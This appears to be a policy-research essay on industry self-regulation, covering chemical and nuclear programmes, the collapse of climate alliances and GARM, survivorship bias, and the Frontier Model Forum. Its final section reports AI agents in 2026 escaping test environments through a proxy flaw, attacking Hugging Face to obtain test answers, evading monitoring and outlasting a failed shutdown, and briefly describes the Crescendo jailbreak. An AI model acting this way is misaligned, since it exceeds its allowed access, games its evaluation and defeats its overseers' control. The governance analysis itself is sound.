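Responsible Care may have succeeded in another way, by protecting chemical companies from the effects of each other's accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed Responsible Care. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion rather than reducing emissions. Members have good reason to keep a programme that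 protects them this way, even if it does not reduce pollution.

### How nuclear operators police one another

American nuclear companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Deepwater Horizon commission held INPO up as a model for the oil industry. In a 1994 book about INPO, Joseph Rees considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO combines peer review and confidential ratings with pressure from other chief executives, insurers and a public regulator.

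In a peer review, people who run reactors examine how another company runs its own. They can recognise a bad control-room habit that a checklist would miss. They may also go easy on colleagues who will review them next year, and the chemical industry's experience in 1996 suggests that peers are not necessarily good inspectors.

INPO's rating condenses the reviewers' long list of findings into a result that a chief executive can compare with other companies' results. Because the rating is confidential, the pressure comes from other executives rather than newspapers. Responsible Care used similar pressure at quarterly regional meetings, where the heads of leading chemical companies urged laggards to follow the codes. Embarrassment among executives therefore cannot fully explain INPO's reputation.

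Nuclear executives have stronger reasons to act on it. A meltdown at one company's reactor could lead the government to restrict everyone's, and there are few enough companies for each to watch the others. Rees adds that regulation limited economic competition between them. An electricity company in a protected market is less likely than a chemical company to lose sales by spending more on safety than its rivals.

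An insurer can charge more to cover a plant with a bad rating. If the rating adds $2 million a year to the premium and the necessary repairs cost $5 million, the repairs pay for themselves in two and a half years. An owner who plans to close the plant in two years would save only $4 million and might not make them. Insurance can also make owners less careful, since someone else will pay for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, an employee of an AI insurance company, argues that insurers reduce harm only when their inspections and prices outweigh this effect. He thinks they are most likely to do so for catastrophes, where the market gives companies too little reason to be careful and people are worst at judging the risk.

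The last source of pressure is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut down a reactor. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had given the NRC its assessment of a plant only twice in about two decades. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Although such cases are rare, a company that knows INPO can do this has a reason to cooperate well beforehand. The chemical association could only threaten to expel a member, which would have left the plant running.

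King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the judgement. The later certification studies complicate this conclusion. Responsible Care's outside auditors were informed outsiders, but they could only withhold a certificate, whereas the NRC can stop a company from selling electricity. If that difference in power is the important one, adding auditors to a voluntary programme would achieve little unless companies that lost the certificate also lost customers or their licence.

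Operators around the world set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and reformed it after the Fukushima accident of 2011. No world regulator can close a reactor in response to WANO's findings, so its influence depends more on the companies themselves and on how strict each national regulator is. WANO's survival after Fukushima shows that operators still wanted such a body, but neither its survival nor a single accident shows whether its reviews prevent accidents.

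### Why falling incident rates prove little

A fall in incidents at nuclear plants after an industry body starts work is not enough to show that the body caused it. In the chemical industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during the period that King and Lenox studied. The industry association could have credited its Responsible Care programme with the fall, but a comparison with non-members showed that members had improved no faster.

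Nuclear power lacks a comparison between companies that adopted a safety programme and companies that did not. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to adopt such a programme at the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify. The effects of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island are also hard to separate from those of the public regulator's response to the accident and operators' growing experience.

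The industry's incident rate can also fall because the worst plants close. Suppose 100 reactors have 100 incidents a year, and the ten worst account for 50 of them. If those ten close, the remaining 90 reactors have 50 incidents a year. The rate falls from 1 incident per reactor to 0.56, a drop of 44%, although no reactor has become safer.

Following individual plants would avoid this problem, but a plant rated poorly after an unusually bad year will often do better the next year anyway. King and Lenox saw the same pattern in pollution, where the worst performers tended to improve fastest, partly because an accidental release one year is unlikely to recur the next. A useful study would compare plants with similar records that were reviewed at different times and check whether incidents dropped soon after each review. It would need incident figures from the regulator, because a plant may change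 how fully it reports problems once its peers are watching.

### The case for and against secrecy

Secrecy encourages honesty. An engineer who has found a faulty valve may tell a visitor from another plant but keep quiet if the report could be used in a lawsuit or reach the news. Managers may also invite tougher reviews if a bad result will not immediately alarm investors and neighbours.

But secrecy also protects companies that hear about their faults and do nothing. King and Lenox describe how an industry programme can become a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. People who live near a plant bear some of its risks, but they cannot press its owner to improve if they do not know the plant is among the worst.

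Whether a confidential or a public review makes a plant safer depends on how many problems the company fixes after each. Suppose staff reveal 20 problems in a confidential review but only 12 if the report will be public, and publicity makes the company fix 11 of the 12. The confidential review is better for safety if the company would fix 15 of the 20 problems without publicity, but worse if it would fix only eight. Outsiders cannot tell how many the company would fix in private unless someone independent sees the repairs.

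The strongest argument for INPO's confidentiality is that the NRC inspects plants independently, so the public does not have to rely on INPO alone. An owner who ignores a private warning from INPO may also face a public order from the NRC. The same secrecy is much harder to defend where the regulator is weak or depends on the industry for its information.

INPO could share ten-year-old ratings with independent researchers after removing the plants' names, as BSEE did with operators' names before giving offshore audit data to the Center for Offshore Safety. The researchers could then check whether plants with poor ratings went on to have more incidents, and whether those that acted on their reviews had fewer.

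## Bodies that closed and the problem of studying only survivors

Researchers could study Responsible Care and INPO at length because both lasted. Programmes that close after a few years are easier to overlook. Three industry bodies closed between April 2024 and October 2025 after American politicians accused their members of colluding: the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

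The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the two net-zero alliances, so they were not entirely private. But companies chose whether to join, and the rules bound only members.

### Insurers leave before the first deadline

UNEP launched the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in July 2021 with eight large insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers). Members promised to cut the net greenhouse gas emissions of the activities they insured to zero by 2050. By January 2023 the Alliance had 29 members, which collected about 15% of the world's insurance premiums, according to UNEP's finance initiative (UNEP FI, 2023).

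That month the Alliance published its first rules with deadlines. Existing members had to publish at least one of five types of target by 31 July 2023. A year later they would need a target in each of three categories: cutting emissions, engaging with clients and insuring the transition to cleaner energy.

Members began to leave before the first deadline. Munich Re, one of the founders, withdrew on 31 March because it saw "material antitrust risks" in working with other insurers on climate goals (Munich Re, 2023). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so insurers that jointly refused to cover oil companies might be organising an illegal boycott. Zurich and Hannover Re also left within weeks (Dyson, S&P Global, 2023).

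On 15 May, 23 Republican state attorneys general sent the members a letter demanding documents. They suspected breaches of antitrust law and of laws that stop insurers from changing their terms for reasons unrelated to risk. They also blamed the insurers for higher fuel prices and inflation (Utah Attorney General, 2023). The law firm Debevoise noted in *Net Zero Insurance Alliance* (2023) that the letter did not allege specific violations in detail. It added that nobody had brought a claim by June, but that an investigation alone could be long and expensive.

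American states regulate insurers, so hostile state officials had more power over them than over banks (Jessop, 2024, *Global Insurers’ Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus*). Ten days after the letter, three more members left on a single day: Allianz, SCOR and AXA, which chaired the Alliance (Reuters, 2023, *Insurers flee climate alliance after ESG backlash in the U.S*). The chief executive of Lloyd's of London warned that the Alliance might fall apart unless it made its rules less prescriptive (Jain, 2023, *AXA and Allianz have announced their exit from the NZIA*).

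UNEP dropped every obligation to set or publish targets on 5 July. *UN Climate Alliance Scraps Emissions Rules for Insurers After Exodus* (Wilkes, 2023) reports that the Alliance had 12 members by then, down from a peak of 30. On 25 April 2024 UNEP closed the Alliance and opened the Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero, which does not require targets. *New UN multistakeholder forum to drive progress on the insurance transition* (UNEP FI, 2024) lists 19 insurers, 16 regulators and 11 research and campaign organisations as the Forum's first members. At least six of the insurers had belonged to the Alliance, including Aviva and Generali. AXA, Allianz, Munich Re and Zurich did not join.

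### Advertisers close a body that X had sued

The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) created the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. Earlier that year a gunman had livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and several brands had found their advertisements next to terrorist propaganda. GARM wrote voluntary standards, including a "Brand Safety Floor" that described content advertisers should avoid funding.

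WFA (2024) credits GARM's tools with cutting the share of advertisements beside harmful content from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023. Like the nuclear industry's incident rates, these figures have no comparison group.

In April 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee (2024) told the head of GARM that GARM's members might be breaking antitrust law by jointly withholding money from "disfavored content". The committee held a hearing on 10 July, *Collusion in the Global Alliance for Responsible Media* (2024), and sent demand letters to more than 40 companies, according to the Latin Times. The committee's Democrats replied in *Delusion of Collusion* that the majority had relied on "cherry picked documents" and that advertisers had their own reasons to avoid X, formerly Twitter.

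X sued the WFA and several advertisers in early August, alleging that they had organised a boycott after Elon Musk bought the platform. MediaPost's *House Judiciary Report Alleges GARM Colluded With Foreign Governments* notes that Twitter had been a founding member of GARM and that X had rejoined under Musk before it sued. The WFA closed GARM on 9 August, and its closure notice does not mention any members leaving.

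On 26 March 2026, more than 19 months later, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit. She found that X had not shown the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent, even if it had lost revenue (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026)). Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* reported that the dismissal was "with prejudice", which means X cannot simply file the same claim again. The ruling does not establish whether the advertisers coordinated their decisions. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reported that Boyle also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, without considering its merits.

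A body with enough money to wait for the judgment might therefore have survived. GARM would still have faced the committee, which published a second report about it after it closed.

### Banks loosen their rules after the largest have left

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021. Its members had to set 2030 targets for all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors, and base those targets on scenarios in which global warming stays within 1.5°C or exceeds it only slightly and temporarily.

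The Alliance made its rules stricter in March 2024, when it had more than 140 members, three times as many as at its launch. Members voted to extend the targets to capital markets work, in which banks help companies sell shares and bonds. The change required more than half of the members to vote and two-thirds of the votes to be in favour, according to UNEP FI (2024). Jessop counted 143 members, so 48 banks could have changed the rules for everyone if only 72 had voted. The Alliance said the result comfortably passed both thresholds.

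The departures began in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). By the end of January the six largest American banks had left, and five leading Canadian banks followed within weeks.

In April 2025 the remaining members voted to weaken the rules. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reported that the new version only "recommended" what previous versions had said banks "shall" do. According to the campaign group BankTrack, banks no longer had to explain why they had not followed the guidance, and members dropped the capital markets requirement before it was due to take effect that November.

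British and Swiss banks also left. On 27 August the Alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on ending membership altogether (UNEP FI 2025). It announced the result on 3 October and closed that day. A spokesperson told ESG Dive (2025) that the vote also gave it a mandate to spend six to 12 months working out how to continue the work in another form.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

| Body | Reason the organisers gave for closing | Reason the events suggest |
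|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | An "evolution" in UNEP's work with insurers | Members with American business feared state officials |
| GARM | Allegations had drained its money and staff time | The same, with a lawsuit it could not afford |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Published guidance would serve banks better than a membership body | Many of the largest members had left under American political pressure |

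The WFA's explanation for closing GARM is plausible. The WFA gave notice within days of the lawsuit, and GARM could not afford to fight the case, according to Marketing Week's *WFA makes ‘difficult decision’ to discontinue GARM following X lawsuit*. The closure may also have protected the advertisers from further demands for documents, but the WFA did not give that as a reason.

UNEP's announcement about the insurers does not mention the attorneys general, but it does name the new Forum's antitrust lawyers, who came from three international firms. Dyson (2024) reported that the Forum's chairman called it an "even safer space" than the Alliance. During the departures of 2023, UNEP had acknowledged that the companies reconsidering their membership tended to have significant business in the United States (UNEP FI's *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme*). Together, these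 statements are strong evidence that legal risk ended the Alliance.

The banks' motives are harder to establish. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. But a bank that wanted to lend more to oil companies could have used that allegation as an excuse to leave. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* gives a different reason, in effect that the Alliance had already helped banks set their first targets. A researcher could test whether antitrust risk was the main motive by checking whether banks without large American businesses stayed longer.

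These closures count against Delimatsis's claim that private bodies dissolve because private challengers make them less relevant. No rival alliance took the insurers or banks away. American officials did much of the damage, but they did not take over the work, which is what Cafaggi would expect officials to do in an emergency. The attorneys general objected to insurers setting climate targets together and did not want to set such targets themselves. They did not need to ban the Alliance, because it depended on members who could leave at any time.

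### Did weaker rules delay the end?

Both climate alliances weakened their rules to keep members and closed within ten months. *Dropping the obligation to set emission reduction targets will turn the NZIA*, by the campaign group Insure Our Future, had warned that the insurers' alliance would be an "empty shell" without targets.

In an invented example, membership in a standard-setting body is worth $1 million a year to an insurer, through shared methods and a better reputation. It also brings a 10% chance each year of an investigation that would cost the insurer $20 million. The expected cost is $2 million a year, which is more than the benefit, so the insurer leaves.

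Suppose the alliance drops its targets and the chance of an investigation falls to 4%. The expected cost is now $800,000, and the insurer would stay if membership were still worth $1 million. But customers are less impressed by a membership without obligations, and if its value falls to $500,000, the insurer leaves anyway.

Most of the departures happened before the rules were weakened, so the weaker rules cannot explain them. The insurers' alliance had already lost most of its members, and the largest American and Canadian banks had already left the banks' alliance. The Dutch bank Triodos announced its departure on the day the banks' alliance weakened its rules. The new rules may have prompted it to leave, but the timing alone does not prove this.

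UNEP turned the target rules into a voluntary guide and encouraged non-members to use it too. This removed much of the reason for the remaining insurers to stay, because an insurer outside the Alliance could follow the same methods without the legal risk. According to Jessop, some insurers still found membership too prescriptive and worried about state regulators. The attorneys general had objected to collaboration between competitors, and dropping the targets did not end that collaboration.

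The insurers' alliance survived for almost ten months after it dropped its targets, and the banks' alliance for less than six months after its April vote. Either might have closed sooner with stricter rules, but no similar alliance kept its rules under the same pressure, so there is no direct comparison. The closest is the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, for pension funds and other large investors. The attorneys general's letter also challenged its requirements, yet it had 85 members in June 2023 and no mass departures, according to Debevoise. An accusation of collusion was therefore not enough to make most of an alliance's members leave within weeks.

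Leaving was also much easier than abandoning one of ISDA's contracts or LIBOR. A bank that left could still lend to the same customers, who did not need their bank to belong to the alliance. These bodies had no comparable network effect and no gatekeeper to keep members from leaving.

### What outlasted the alliances

The guidance survived better than the organisations. UNEP FI keeps the insurers' target rules online as a voluntary guide. Its page on *Net Zero Banking* shows that it published a new edition of the banks' guidance on the day their alliance closed and was still adding reports in June 2026, including one on aviation. After GARM closed, two industry groups took over its unfinished work on measuring the environmental impact of advertising (Australian Marketing Institute, *Scope3 steps up as WFA discontinues GARM*, 2024).

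Some companies also kept their commitments. AXA published its first targets for its insurance customers' emissions about a month after it left. Singapore's three banks said they would carry on as before, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure*.

These promises are weak evidence of conduct. According to UNEP FI, the banking guidance and its supporting material helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector targets. That is between three and four per bank. The rules covered nine sectors, though some banks may lend little in several of them. A target reduces emissions only if the bank changes its lending, and without an alliance, a bank can drop a target without breaking any promise to its peers. Lending figures for the next few years would therefore be better evidence of conduct than the continued publication of guidance.

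### How many bodies close?

To estimate how often private standard-setters close, researchers would need a list of every such body that faced a crisis, a period to follow them over and a definition of closure. The definition can greatly change the estimate. ESG Today's *Munich Re Exits Net Zero Insurance Alliance* lists the insurers' and banks' alliances among the seven groups that belonged to the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero.

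| What counts as closure by October 2025 | Closed groups | Share of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| The group has ended and has no successor yet | 1 | 14% |
| The group has ended, even if it has a successor | 2 | 29% |
| The group has ended or suspended its work | 3 | 43% |

The first row counts only the banks' alliance, because UNEP had replaced the insurers' alliance with the Forum. The last row adds the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, which suspended its activities in early 2025 after the investment company BlackRock left. A suspended body can resume, so the count also depends on the date of counting.

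All seven groups worked on climate finance and shared many of the same opponents, so these percentages are not closure rates for private standard-setters in general. Bodies that certify farms or write accounting rules face quite different risks.

The period a study covers matters just as much. A study that ended in March 2024 would have described the banks' alliance as a success that had tripled its membership and then tightened its rules. In June 2023 even Debevoise, which had just described the insurers' departures, thought the viability of such initiatives did not appear to be threatened.

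### What survivors cannot show

Suppose 100 private bodies face a crisis. Forty survive, and 30 of those reform their rules. A researcher who studies only the survivors finds that 75% reformed and may conclude that reform helps bodies survive. If none of the 60 that closed had reformed, only 30% of all 100 would have reformed, and reform would look even more useful than the researcher thought.

But bodies that close may have reformed too, as both climate alliances did. The value of reform depends on how many of them did so:

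| Closed bodies that had reformed | Share of all 100 that reformed | Survival among those that reformed | Survival among those that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 30% | 100% | 14% |
| 45 of 60 | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| 55 of 60 | 85% | 35% | 67% |

The researcher sees the same 40 survivors in every row, but reform appears to help bodies survive in the first, makes no difference in the second and goes with a lower chance of survival in the third. Even the third row would not prove that reform is harmful, because the bodies in the most danger may be the most likely to try it.

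Published case collections have a version of this problem. The book on resilience edited by Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz includes ISO, whose survival was never at stake, and the Institute of International Finance, which recovered after losing members. Verdier's chapter covers the bankers' association that lost LIBOR, so the book does not study only survivors. But a book about resilience tends to include bodies that lasted, and it provides more evidence about what those bodies did than about whether the same actions failed elsewhere.

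Surviving bodies are also easier to study. Bijlmakers could interview current ISO officials, but GARM's staff no longer have an organisation to speak for, and much of the public record about GARM comes from a congressional majority that called its closure a "big win".

Adding closed bodies to a sample helps only if the researcher did not choose them all for the same reason. The three bodies in this section all closed under pressure from American politicians within 18 months, so they may make political attack seem more likely to close a body than it is. Other closures need separate treatment. The Public Oversight Board's members voted to close it when a government replacement was already on the way, and the Bangladesh Accord had always planned to hand over its work.

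A better collection would start with a list made before anyone knew the outcome, such as every certification scheme in one industry on a particular date. For each scheme, the researcher would record any crisis, any reform and whether the reform made the rules stricter or weaker. Without that last detail, the insurers' alliance, which dropped its targets, and WADA, which tightened its control of laboratories, would both count simply as bodies that reformed.

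## How AI industry safety bodies have responded to the incidents of 2026

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry safety body for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) when they broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that their models had escaped from test environments, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

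This crisis is ongoing, so researchers can follow the Forum before anyone knows whether it will keep its role. For the same reason, much of the evidence consists of promises the companies have had only a few months to keep.

### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its tasks are to identify good safety practices and support the development of standards, to advance safety research, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. It concentrates on the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

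The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each of the six companies and none from outside the membership. Judging by their job titles, at least four work in policy or external affairs. In September 2024, *Our mission* said that a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field would inform the Forum's work. The version online two years later does not mention such a board.

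The Forum is small, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If its six members shared the $3 million equally, each paid $500,000, the most any brand paid in a year for the Bangladesh Accord's inspections. In those two years, 55% to 61% of the Forum's spending went on programmes and most of the rest on administration.

The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund for outside research that its four founders and several philanthropists set up in 2023. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. The Forum then took over and awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One of the fund's grants supported a 322-question test of how well a model can help with laboratory work on viruses. Such tests are useful to regulators as well as companies, but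 the developers whose models the researchers examine now control the body that awards the money.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build or deploy advanced models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support outside research. It must also have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, and promise to fund the Forum for at least three years. The page sets no level of danger at which a member must stop a release, so a company could meet the published conditions and still release every model it reviews. The page also doesn't mention later checks or expulsion. The Forum's agreements with its members may cover these points.

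The Frontier Model Forum writes guidance, does hardly any monitoring of companies after they join and, as far as its public documents show, enforces nothing. Its *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports as of September 2026, on subjects such as how to test a model before release and what level of danger should trigger extra safeguards. The membership conditions do not require members to follow this guidance.

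The Forum says it does not lobby, but it has other ways to influence public rules. It answered five government consultations between September 2024 and March 2026, the last on the security of AI agents. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

The Partnership on AI is older and broader than the Forum. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its partners include universities and charities as well as companies. Like the Forum, it publishes voluntary guidance and cannot punish a company that ignores it. Its wider membership gives outsiders a place in discussions, which they lack on the Forum's board, but no way to stop a release.

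### What members may tell one another

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

Competitors have good reason to keep such information to themselves, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to talk to each other. The agreement therefore restricts how a member may use a warning. The member can use it to improve its own safety tests or its defences against attack, for example, but not to make its products more attractive.

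In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum described the agreement's first year as promising. It wrote that sharing had led to safety and security improvements at member companies, but the brief gives no examples or figures.

The Forum published this brief on 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It separates three activities that people often confuse. The table's last column applies each to an agent that escapes from a test.

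| Activity | Who does it | When | After an agent escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Developers, researchers and governments | Continuously | The developer tells competitors which software flaw the agent used |
| Incident reporting | The developer, to a public authority | Within a set period after a serious incident | The developer tells the authority which systems the agent entered |
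| Incident response | The developer's own teams, with outside help | At once | Engineers stop the agent and close the flaw |

The Forum wants companies to report serious incidents to the authorities under precise definitions, and to discuss near misses through voluntary channels. It reasons that a company will keep quiet about a near miss if mentioning it to a competitor creates a duty to tell a regulator. It also thinks a very broad duty would overwhelm regulators with minor reports.

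Suppose a regulator has time to investigate 50 reports a year and picks them at random. If a narrow law produces 60 reports, 30 of them serious, the regulator will investigate about 25 serious ones. If a broad law produces 1,000 reports, 40 of them serious, it will investigate about two.

A regulator would not pick at random, though, and sorting reports by severity removes much of this problem. The example also leaves out a drawback of the narrow law, which is that the company decides whether an event was serious enough to report. The Forum recommends that companies with a duty to report help write the definition.

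The brief ends with a warning that companies and governments will find today's arrangements hard to change once a serious incident makes them act in a hurry.

### How the agents got out

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an agent can exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests than its public models are.

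The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's account of what followed. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy, a server that stores copies of files so that other machines don't have to download them from the internet. They then gained wider permissions and reached a machine with internet access. They concluded that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, might have the answers to the test, and attacked it.

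In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed breaches by its own models, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

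Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on 23 September that in June an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI then disclosed incidents involving American federal agencies. On 20 September an automatic shutdown failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. The incidents range from evading monitoring to escaping a test environment, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

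The Forum's sharing agreement only partly covers these events. It defines threats as attempts to access or manipulate a model, whereas in July the models were the attackers. A company could still have warned its competitors under the heading of dangerous capabilities, which includes cyberattacks and models that act on their own. But it could have warned them only about incidents it had noticed, and the agreement makes nobody outside the company responsible for looking for them.

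### What the Forum has published since July

The Forum published two briefs in July, one on testing models in several languages and one on AI agents that use biological tools. As of 10 September, its list of publications had no title about the Hugging Face attack or the other escapes, although the Forum had published a brief on security practices for AI agents on 3 June.

The list cannot show whether the Forum helped its members after the attack. Meserole (2026) testified that the Forum shares some information on its website and keeps a private channel for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. A warning about the flaw in OpenAI's test environment would have belonged in that channel, where outsiders would not see it.

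The Forum's main public act since then has been to release a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In *Explained*, Kumari describes a jailbreak called Crescendo, in which the user starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a forbidden subject. Microsoft, which identified Crescendo, said the technique could defeat a model's safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

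The Forum had released version 1.0 of the method by 10 November. That day, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws. The method applies only to cyberattacks, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor scores four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

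One jailbreak might be simple enough for anyone to paste into a chat window but produce only basic code that is already easy to find. Another might take an expert a week to set up but lead the model to write working attacks on hospital networks. Without a common scale, one company may fix the first immediately because many people are using it, while another treats the second as urgent. The Forum hopes that shared ratings will help companies deal with the more dangerous one first.

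The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is accepting public comments until 21 December. Its announcement quotes executives from every member except Meta, which does not necessarily mean that Meta objects. Anthropic published an early draft of its own jailbreak scale in July. The Forum's version may be based on that draft, though the announcement does not mention it.

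The rating method addresses a different problem from the one in July, when the barrier between OpenAI's test and the internet failed. OpenAI had already reduced its agents' refusals for the test, so nobody had to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The method may well help against criminals who misuse a public model, but it would not have kept the agents inside the test environment. The Forum presents it as part of its wider work on cyber risks and does not call it a response to the Hugging Face incident.

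### What the companies did on their own

Soon after the attack, on 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. On 18 August OpenAI published new development standards and disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI. At the end of September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. By mid-November a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the newest entries in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The cancellation therefore did not delay the next model for long, though OpenAI may have corrected the faults in between.

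In February 2026, five months before the attack, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer reported the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic argued that when one careful developer stops and others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

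The same reasoning supports a joint slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September. He proposed permanent access for outside evaluators, common safety standards among the leading companies, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that companies already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

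Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a company could notice an escape that its staff had missed or preferred not to mention. The Forum does not do this kind of monitoring. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, and few evaluators are available. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust".

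Amodei also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the companies could agree on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", in which established companies use rules to keep out new competitors. The companies therefore face the legal risk that drove insurers out of their climate alliance, even when they cooperate on safety.

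In July, more than 1,200 people at AI companies, including senior staff at four of the Forum's six members, signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that tools for coordinating a slowdown did not yet exist, which implies that they did not consider the Forum such a tool. The signatories disagreed about the remedy, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, preferred that the companies design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

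The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The six signatories, named in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), are not the same six companies that belong to the Forum.

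| Company | Member of the Forum | Signed the accord | Named in reports as planning a new standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No |

### A regulator without a supervisor

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

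*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certifying auditors would make it an accreditation body. When Stan wrote, the companies had not made clear how the authority would enforce its rules.

The companies modeled the new authority on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a broker or bar it from the business. Its power comes largely from the law, which requires most brokers to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. The new authority would have no government oversight. Unless a law or a large customer required membership, a developer that disliked a rule could leave and keep selling its models.

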